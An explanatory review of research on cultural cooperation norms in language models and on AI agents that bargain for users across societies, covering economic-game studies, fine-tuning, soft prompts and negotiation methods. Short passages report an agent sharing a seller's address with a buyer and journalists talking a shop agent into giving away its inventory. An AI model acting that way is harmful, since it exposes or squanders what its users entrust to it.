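| Cooperate when moving first | 30 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| Cooperate after cooperation | 31 | 98 | 0 | 89 |
| Cooperate after defection | 6 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Invest in the trust game | 44 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Return money in the trust game | 33 | 95 | 55 | 88 |
| Offer an equal split | 51 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Accept an unequal split | 91 | 92 | 56 | 49 |

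In the game it was trained on, the self-interested agent stopped returning cooperation entirely, as a self-interested player should. But it always cooperated when moving first, even though its own predictions of the other player's behavior implied that defecting would earn more. Training carried over only partly to the trust game, where the agent returned money 55 percent of the time, although a self-interested player should never return any.

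In the ultimatum game, training an agent for self-interest produced costly punishment, a behaviour that self-interest rules out. The least generous split gave the responder 15 points, compared with 10 for rejecting it, so a self-interested player should accept. The agent rejected it every time, while people accepted it 81 percent of the time. Lu and colleagues call the agent's overall acceptance rate of 56 percent high, but it should have been 100 percent. In theory, the moral agent should also accept any offer, but it accepted the least generous split only 2 percent of the time.

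The training data may have been too narrow. In the training game, the second player always gets a higher payoff by choosing the option that is worse for the first player. The examples therefore included no cases where hurting the first player would lower the second player's own payoff.

The training also affected tasks that look less like games. When two agents set prices as competing sellers and the prompt stressed competition, the self-interested agent charged the price that theory predicts for self-interested sellers. The moral agent charged much less than that, and the original GPT-4o charged slightly more. In questions about self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more lives, the self-interested agent was less willing to buy one if family members were on board, while the moral agent was equally willing either way.

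Describing the preferences in the prompt changed GPT-4o's play much less systematically than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning can therefore give a model a different social preference, but a society's norms are harder to write as a formula than self-interest, and even self-interest carried over poorly.

### Learned prompts for four countries

Soft prompt tuning improves the prompt without changing the model. A model converts each word or word fragment of a prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt consists of vectors that needn't correspond to any words, so a computer can adjust them freely. The developer puts these vectors before the user's question and can use a different set for each country. Control vectors also steer a model with numbers, but they act on its internal activity instead of its input.

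In *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025) learned soft prompts for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. They used Hofstede's survey, which turns a set of answers into six national scores, such as individualism. The scores can be calculated only after a model has answered the whole survey, so the researchers couldn't correct it answer by answer, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and used an evolutionary search instead. They started with seven candidate prompts of ten vectors each, gave the model the survey with each one, and measured the average distance between its scores and the country's real scores. They then mixed and altered the candidates, favouring the best, for up to 50 rounds.

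The search brought the scores closer to the target in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, the average distance fell from 21.9 points to 2.9. This mainly shows that the search worked, since the same questions were used for training and for measuring success.

Soft prompts generally ranked the countries more accurately on the scales of the World Values Survey, which the search did not use. But an ordinary prompt with hand-written examples of a country's culture came closer to the real scores in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia.

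Masoud and colleagues also asked three OpenAI models which of two replies was more culturally appropriate, and the models usually chose the one produced with the soft prompt. OpenAI's models are doubtful judges of this because they tend to have the same cultural default that the soft prompts were meant to correct. None of these tests involved dividing money, trusting a partner or punishing anyone.

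### Does training on survey answers change behaviour?

A model trained on individual survey questions may memorise the answers. To avoid this problem, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested a question on a topic they had left out of the training. They asked how important God is in a person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10, and compared the answers with those of 63 groups of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by country, sex, age and education.

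The answers of Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, matched those of some groups of Americans least closely. Fine-tuning it on how the five worst-matched groups answered 236 questions on topics other than religion took less than 14 minutes. Its answers about God then moved closer to those of all five groups, and the average error fell by 16.8 percent.

But the groups the model fitted worst were now all older Chinese people instead of Americans. Most Chinese respondents say that God is unimportant to them, while the most common American answer is 10. If training made Bielik give higher answers for everyone, it would fit Americans better and Chinese people worse. A model can therefore become a better fit for the society it was trained on without learning to tell societies apart.

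In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on a survey also affects judgements about concrete situations, which survey questions on new topics don't measure. They had three small models rate 594 statements about ten basic values, such as security and benevolence. They then trained a separate copy of each model for each value, using low ratings for that value's statements and the model's usual ratings for the rest.

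The copies then judged real conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, a person who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the person who refused. In the table, a positive number means the model's verdicts moved in the expected direction.

| Value lowered in training | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
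|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Benevolence | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Power | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Conformity | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |

Training on survey answers changed most of the verdicts, but by very different amounts. For conformity, the survey ratings changed but the verdicts didn't change with them in any of the three models. Conformity includes restraint and deference to others' expectations, which makes it the value closest to following a social norm. Nie and colleagues found that descriptions of actions transferred better than descriptions of restraint, so training statements that describe actions might work better.

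Judging someone else's conflict is closer to behaviour than giving a rating, but the model still doesn't have to give anything up. The study also trained models on abstract values rather than on answers from people in any particular country.

*The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025) reports fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on questions that people in different countries had asked online, including in Reddit forums for Brazil, Britain and the Philippines. When given open-ended statements, a version with a small trainable add-on responded with a question 75 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a version whose own parameters had changed. Instructions alone produced no questions. The training data recorded real behaviour but not cooperation, and the same kind of training could use decisions from economic games instead.

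### What would a direct test need?

A direct test would train a model on the decisions of individual players from several societies, together with the exact rules they played under. The researchers would leave one society and one game out of the training data. Suppose they train on the public goods and dictator games in fifteen cities, and leave out Athens and the ultimatum game. The model then faces four tests:

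| | Public goods and dictator games | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| **The fifteen cities** | Can it reproduce play it has seen? | Does a city's norm carry over to a new game? |
| **Athens** | Can it predict a new society in a familiar game? | Can it predict a new society in a new game? |

The new game matters because a habit learned in one game may not carry over to another. The self-interested agent always defected when moving second in its training game, as self-interest requires, but in the ultimatum game it rejected offers that a self-interested player would accept. The new society matters because a model could do well on the fifteen cities by memorizing a separate habit for each city's name. To do well on Athens, it would have to combine its general knowledge of Greece with what it had learned about how norms differ between societies.

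The researchers would also need a second model, trained on the same decisions with the city labels shuffled. If both models did equally well on Athens, training would have only taught them to play more like people in general. Comparing them with the original model, told to play as someone from Athens, would show whether training had helped at all. One society is too few, so the researchers should repeat the procedure with each city left out in turn. At least some of the results should be new, because a model's training data may already describe published experiments.

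None of the training studies described here trained a model on people's real behaviour in some games and then tested it on a game left out of training. Lu and colleagues left out two games but generated their data from formulas, while Czolgowski and Iyasele left out a question but trained on survey answers. Training on real behaviour at scale is feasible, since Binz and co-authors fine-tuned a model called Centaur in 2025 on a large collection of human decisions in psychology experiments (discussed in Lu and colleagues). A test of cooperation norms would also need data from several societies that played under the same rules.

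Training could still be useful even if it failed on Athens. The Achuar and the Quichua live in the same village but make very different offers, and data from other places might not reveal that difference, however much of it there was. Developers could still train a model on the society it will serve, if they have the data.

### What training on a society can lose

A model trained only on a country's typical answer won't reflect how people there differ. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained on each group's most common answer but judged the result against the full distribution of answers. In the dictator games that Capraro and colleagues collected, the most common choice was to give nothing, so a model trained only on that choice would always keep everything, even though most people gave something.

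Training on each person's decision avoids this, because if one third of players in the data give nothing, the model can learn to give nothing about one third of the time. But an agent acting for one user has to make one decision, and the national spread doesn't show which one that user would want. Measured traits of the user, as in the trait-based personas, would probably help more than nationality, which only weakly predicts these preferences.

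Data are also scarce for many societies. Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks in place of Poles, who were missing from the latest round of the World Values Survey, and dropped nine of their 72 planned groups because each had fewer than ten respondents. Far fewer people have played the games than have answered surveys. The sixteen-city experiment had about 70 students per city, and the Tsimane results come from 70 offers. Training on so few decisions could teach a model to treat the quirks of one class or village as national norms.

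Training a model to match a society's norms accurately would copy the harmful ones too. A model that had learned to play like the students in Muscat or Athens would sometimes pay to punish people for contributing. Developers would have to decide which parts of a society's behaviour to reproduce, and they couldn't make that decision from survey or game data alone.

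## What happens when agents with one default deal with people everywhere?

An agent that splits money the same way everywhere will get its user good terms in some societies and poor terms in others. Companies have already released agents that shop, message and bargain for people, but reports of their failures concern mishaps and differences in skill more than culture. Experiments suggest that people in different countries treat such agents differently. Developers could keep one default and disclose it, adapt the default to the place, let the user choose, or have culturally different agents negotiate, but each option has a serious drawback.

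### Which tasks depend on norms?

An agent here is a language model that can act for its user, such as by sending messages or paying for goods. AI companies are rolling out agents that shop online, but some retailers, including Amazon, block them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026).

Buying a kettle at the listed price hardly involves cooperation norms, because the seller has already decided what to accept. Haggling over a used bicycle resembles the ultimatum game, because the seller can refuse the offer and leave both sides without a deal. An agent that pays a deposit before delivery trusts the seller, like the first player in the trust game. An agent that disputes a charge or writes a bad review punishes someone, which usually takes some of the user's time.

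*Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) recounts how the tech reviewer Matt Robb used Muse, Meta's agent, to sell something on Facebook Marketplace. By Robb's account, Muse gave a buyer the pickup address and arranged a deal, and the buyer turned up unexpectedly. An agent that shares an address is deciding how far to trust a buyer, and no single rule for that will suit every society. But one seller's account isn't enough to tell whether Muse is generally too trusting, let alone whether it follows American norms of trust.

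In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers of real goods in a week-long classified market for employees at the company's San Francisco office. The agents closed 186 deals among 69 employees, worth more than $4,000 in total, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. Colleagues in one office probably have similar ideas of a reasonable offer, so the test can't show how agents would fare between strangers in different societies.

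### The same offer in two societies

Suppose an agent has to divide 100 units between its user and a stranger, who can accept or refuse. In this invented example, people in Society A often refuse low offers and people in Society B rarely do. The user's expected payoff is the amount the user keeps multiplied by the chance that the stranger accepts. If a stranger in Society A has a 0.5 chance of accepting an offer of 30, the user's expected payoff is 70 × 0.5 = 35.

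| Offer | Chance of acceptance in A | User's expected payoff in A | Chance of acceptance in B | User's expected payoff in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 1.0 | 50 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.95 | 66.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 81 |

An equal split is the best of the three offers in Society A but the worst in Society B, where it earns the user 31 units less than offering 10. A default of 10 risks a larger loss, because in Society A it earns 38.5 units less than an equal split. A developer who has to choose one offer for both societies might choose 30, which isn't the best offer in either society but earns at most 14.5 units less than the best.

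The user's payoff doesn't show the effect on the stranger. When the agent in Society B offers 10 instead of 50, the user gains 31 units on average, but the stranger loses 41. The loss is larger than the gain because one offer in ten now fails, leaving both with nothing.

People may also accept terms they consider unfair, especially if they badly need the money. An agent that only maximised its user's payoff would pay people in Society B less just because they rarely refuse.

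The example also assumes that the two sides meet only once. A user who deals with the same supplier every month could lose more from a reputation for low offers than the low offers save. Finally, the example assumes that people respond to an agent's offer as they would to a person's.

### What do people expect of an agent?

People judge some offers differently when a model makes them. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked representative samples of British and American adults how socially appropriate various choices are. Some participants rated a person's choices, while others rated those of a language model acting for a person. To measure shared norms instead of private opinions, the researchers paid a bonus to participants whose rating matched the most common one in their group.

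In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated eleven ways of dividing £10 in the dictator game on a four-step scale from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). They considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both people and models, but rated every gift from £0 to £7 as less appropriate when it came from a model. The average rating of an equal split was 0.20 lower for models, equivalent to three in ten participants rating it one step lower.

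Niszczota and Antoniou conclude that people expect higher, more equal offers from models, though the evidence is mixed. Ratings fell more for stingy divisions than for generous ones, which supports their conclusion. But the rating for an equal split, which isn't stingy, fell almost as much as the rating for a gift of £4, so participants may also have objected to leaving such a decision to a model at all.

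In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it is to refuse each possible offer in the ultimatum game. They found it about as acceptable for a model to refuse an offer on someone's behalf as for a person to refuse it. Refusing an offer of more than half was more acceptable when a model made the offer than when a person did, but refusing an offer of less than half was not. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people see such generous offers as unfair to the person the model represents. Some models do offer more than half, and the Au and the Gnau often refuse such offers even from members of their own group.

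These ratings may not predict how people behave. Niszczota and Antoniou discuss a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and co-authors in which people played the game for several rounds. When an AI made the offers, players rejected low ones more often and generous ones less often. Both samples in the rating study came from rich Western countries, so developers can't assume that people elsewhere expect a model to split money equally.

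### Do people return an agent's trust?

An agent that trusts people will do well only if they repay its trust. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with 604 people in the United States from an earlier experiment. In its trust game, the first player can either stop, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player can either give both players 70 points or take 100 points and leave the first player with nothing.

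Participants knew whether they were playing with a person or an AI agent. The table shows how often second players repaid trust and how many points the first player could expect from trusting them.

| First player | Trust repaid in Japan, % | Trust repaid in the United States, % | Expected points in Japan | Expected points in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 66 | 75 | 46 | 53 |
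| AI agent | 56 | 34 | 39 | 24 |

Americans repaid a person's trust more than twice as often as an agent's. In Japan the gap was much smaller and could be due to chance. An agent that trusted people by default could expect more than the safe 30 points in Japan but less than 30 in the United States, even though people in the two countries treated human partners similarly.

Guilt may explain part of the difference. Participants who had exploited the agent rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Participants in the United States who had exploited a human averaged 1.5. Karpus and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation.

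The experiment differs from dealing with today's agents in several ways. Its agent was a program that cooperated as often as human players had, not a language model. The Japanese data date from 2021. The agent's points benefited nobody. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when a real person received its earnings, so Americans might treat an agent better if they knew it was shopping for someone like them.

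The claim that people in Japan don't exploit agents is also weaker than the claim that they exploit them less than Americans do. The researchers calculated that their study had only a 23 percent chance of detecting a gap between people and agents as small as the one they saw in Japan. In a prisoner's dilemma, Americans cooperated 49 percent of the time with people and 36 percent with agents, while the Japanese rates were 41 and 42 percent. But the difference between the countries was less certain in this game than in the trust game.

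People can also exploit an agent by talking to it. Journalists at The Wall Street Journal persuaded one to give away its entire inventory, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The journalists were testing the agent and were not typical customers, but people will try the same thing with an agent on the open internet.

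### What if the user disagrees with the local norm?

An agent sometimes has to choose between what its user prefers and what people expect locally. Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026), in *Whose Norms?*, built a large set of such conflicts. In one, someone from Niger has eaten at an American restaurant and can either tip the 15 to 20 percent expected there or round the bill to the nearest dollar. Most of the conflicts concern etiquette and customs, such as when to start eating, so they are indirect evidence about fairness and trust.

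Six models chose between following a norm and allowing people's preference to ignore it. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-5.4 mini allowed the preference most often. Mistral 7B nearly always followed the norm, even when both people in the scenario preferred to ignore it. On average, the models allowed preferences more readily in Western, English-speaking and Latin American settings than in most of Asia and the Middle East, so an agent with this habit would be more likely to let people set aside a norm in London than in Delhi.

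Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 of the scenarios and what would be socially appropriate. Participants agreed least about scenarios set in their own country, probably because people know more exceptions to their own customs and rely on simpler impressions of other countries. A norm can therefore look more settled to outsiders than to the people who live with it. A model that has learned about a country mainly from outsiders may apply that country's norms too strictly.

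The models were poor at recognising which scenarios people disagreed about. The best, GPT-5.4 mini, had a correlation of only 0.24 with human disagreement. Telling a model to answer as someone of the participant's country, age and gender helped in some cases and hurt in others. Qwen's average error in estimating how often people allow the preference fell from 19 percentage points to 15, but DeepSeek's rose from 9 to 13.

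### One disclosed default

The simplest policy is to give an agent the same norms everywhere and publish them. A developer might state that the agent offers half unless its user instructs otherwise. Users who dislike the default could change it, and outside researchers could check whether the agent follows it. The agent would also treat strangers in Societies A and B equally. In the British experiment, half was the most appropriate choice for a model as well as for a person.

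The main objection is that no default is neutral between societies. Offering half costs users in Society B 31 units per deal, and disclosing the policy doesn't recover that loss. Disclosure may also weaken the user's position, because a seller who knows an agent always offers half has no reason to settle for less.

A published default also has to be accurate, and a single number would not be enough because a model's behavior can change with its role. Llama 4 Scout, for example, shares as a player but not as an adviser. A developer would have to test an agent in the roles and languages in which people will use it.

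### Adapting to the place

An agent that recognises where it is could offer 50 in Society A and 10 in Society B. If half of its deals are in each society, its user would earn an average of 64.25 units per deal, compared with 50.75 from the best fixed offer, 30. Adapting could also avoid offence, since people may read an offer that is normal in one place as an insult or a boast in another.

This advantage depends on recognising the society correctly. When the agent mistakes each society for the other, the user earns only 29.5 units on average. Adaptation therefore beats a fixed offer of 30 only if the agent is right more than 61 percent of the time:

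29.5 + 34.75 × share correct > 50.75

In the simulated Global Preference Survey, models got the direction of differences between groups of countries right in 58 percent of cases. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest that knowing norms poorly can be worse than ignoring them. A country label is also too coarse where neighbouring communities have different norms. When a buyer in one country deals with a seller in another, it isn't clear whose norms should apply.

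Even adapting perfectly to local norms would raise a moral problem, because some of those norms harm people. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested whether models less aligned with WEIRD values give more answers that conflict with human rights. They gave five older models questions from the World Values Survey. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter.

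In the table, WEIRD alignment is the average of five rank correlations, one each for how Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic a country is. Each measures how strongly the match between a model's answers and a country increases with that trait. The other columns give the percentage of answers that the judges counted as violations.

| Model | WEIRD alignment | Universal Declaration | ASEAN declaration | Arab charter | African charter |
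|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.25 | 13.9 | 16.7 | 13.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Llama 3 | 0.24 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 14.0 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 15.6 |
| BLOOM | 0.17 | 15.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 percent more likely to violate human rights, but this is true only in comparison with GPT-4. GPT-3.5 has about as many violations as Qwen under the Universal Declaration and more than BLOOM under all three regional charters. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are almost equally WEIRD, but their violation rates differ by at least 2 percentage points under every charter, so something other than WEIRD alignment must matter too.

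The measurements are also rough. The judges, GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM, disagreed with the human classification on about 9 percent of a sample of 150 answers, which is more than the difference between any two models. They were also partly assessing their own answers. And they counted some beliefs about facts as violations, such as GPT-4 and BLOOM's answer that opposition candidates are "fairly often" kept from running, which isn't the same as approving of it.

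Other answers do endorse discrimination, such as those from Llama 3 and BLOOM agreeing that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. A developer who adapts an agent to local norms has to decide which ones to exclude, and human rights charters could help with that decision. Zhou and colleagues point out that the regional charters have much the same core principles as the Universal Declaration, so this limit would not be purely Western. But the charters give no guidance on bargaining norms, such as whether an agent should offer 50 or 10 for a bicycle.

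### Following the user's instructions

A third option is to let users decide how hard their agent should bargain and whom it should trust. Asking should work better than guessing from a country label, and the user bears the loss if an offer fails. The American participants who found it more acceptable to refuse a model's overgenerous offers seem to have expected an agent to look after the person it represents.

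The person on the other side of the deal, however, has given the agent no instructions. If every user tells an agent to get the lowest price, people in Society B will receive 10, and agents that follow that instruction will do the most harm where people are least likely to refuse a low offer.

Lawyers face a similar problem, because they represent one side but also have duties to others. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* that Anthropic is consulting law firms on how they defend a client without crushing the opposing party, before it lets its own agents negotiate. The comparison is useful, but lawyers' duties differ between legal systems, so borrowing them could again give agents one country's norms.

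Instructions also don't cover every situation, since few users will say in advance what to do about a late delivery or a stranger who asks for an address. The agent then uses its default, so developers who take this option still have to choose one.

### Negotiation between culturally different agents

Instead of choosing one society's norm, developers could have agents with different cultural values look for a compromise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, fine-tuned agents on World Values Survey answers from eight countries, including the United States, China, Iraq and Thailand. Pairs of agents then negotiated over 457 contentious questions as follows:

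1. Each agent starts with a few statements of its culture's core values on the question, all with equal weight.
2. A program scores every pairing of the two agents' statements and calculates weights at which neither side could do better by changing its own weights alone. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium.
3. Each agent writes new statements in response to the other's position and keeps the one with the highest score, if it improves on the current result.
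4. The process repeats until neither agent can find a better statement. The final weights are the compromise.

A statement scores higher the more it resembles the agent's original position and the other side's current statements, which count equally. It gets a smaller bonus for differing from the agent's earlier statements, which discourages repetition. In one negotiation, agents for the English-speaking and the African-Islamic cultural groups both ended with a weight of about 0.6 on respect for sovereignty and less on other values, such as human rights.

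For comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the agents debate without this procedure. When the American and Thai agents debated, the outcomes drifted toward the American position, whereas the negotiated outcomes stayed near the midpoint. This is the best argument for a structured method, because agents that simply talk until they agree may end up with the underlying model's default.

The main objection is that people never judged whether the compromises were acceptable. The researchers estimated acceptance from how predictable each agent found the other's text. Their method averaged 84 percent on this measure, compared with 41 percent for debate. But the method rewards statements that resemble the other side's, so it should score well on this measure. Two statements can also use similar words and mean opposite things.

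The agents also gave up many of their original positions on ten basic values. They kept 56 percent on average, only slightly more than the 50 percent they kept in debates.

A midpoint isn't necessarily fair or useful either. The midpoint between offers of 50 and 10 is 30, which isn't the best offer in either society. If one side's norm denies people basic rights, the midpoint is a poor compromise. The negotiations were also about opinions, so they don't show whether such agents could agree on how to divide money.

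### Measured and plausible harms

Differences in skill between agents have already cost people money. In Project Deal, sellers whose agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 earned $2.68 more per item on average than those whose agent ran on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, according to VPN Central. The average deal was worth about $22, so each difference was more than a tenth of the average price. Participants with the weaker agent did not clearly notice their disadvantage.

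A poorly suited cultural default could be just as hard to notice. A user in Society B whose agent always offers half would see every deal succeed and have no reason to suspect that lower offers would also have worked. A user in Society A whose agent offers 10 would at least notice the refusals. This harm is plausible, but neither Project Deal nor the reports about Muse and the Journal's agent compare users from different societies, so they don't measure it.

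Karpus and colleagues come closer, because they measured how people in two countries treated the same agent. But that agent wasn't acting on anyone's behalf, so their results don't show how much a real user would lose.

Many agents with the same default could also cause a slower harm by changing what people expect. If most offers in Society B came from agents that always offered half, people there might come to expect half and start refusing offers of 10. Offering half would then become the best choice for users too, and the default would seem to have suited Society B all along. Zhang and colleagues raise the related worry that models with a WEIRD bias could entrench disputed moral beliefs as governments rely more on these models.

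An experiment on institutions and trust that Lin and Gelfand cite suggests that experience can shift norms. But people in Society B would still deal with family, neighbours and human traders, and models from different developers don't have the same default. Those who used to receive 10 might also welcome the change, so not every loss of a local norm is clearly a harm.

Adaptation could also interfere with norms by keeping them from changing. An agent trained on an old survey might keep offering 10 after people in Society B had begun to consider that unfair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that values change and that agents built on survey data would need newer data to keep up.
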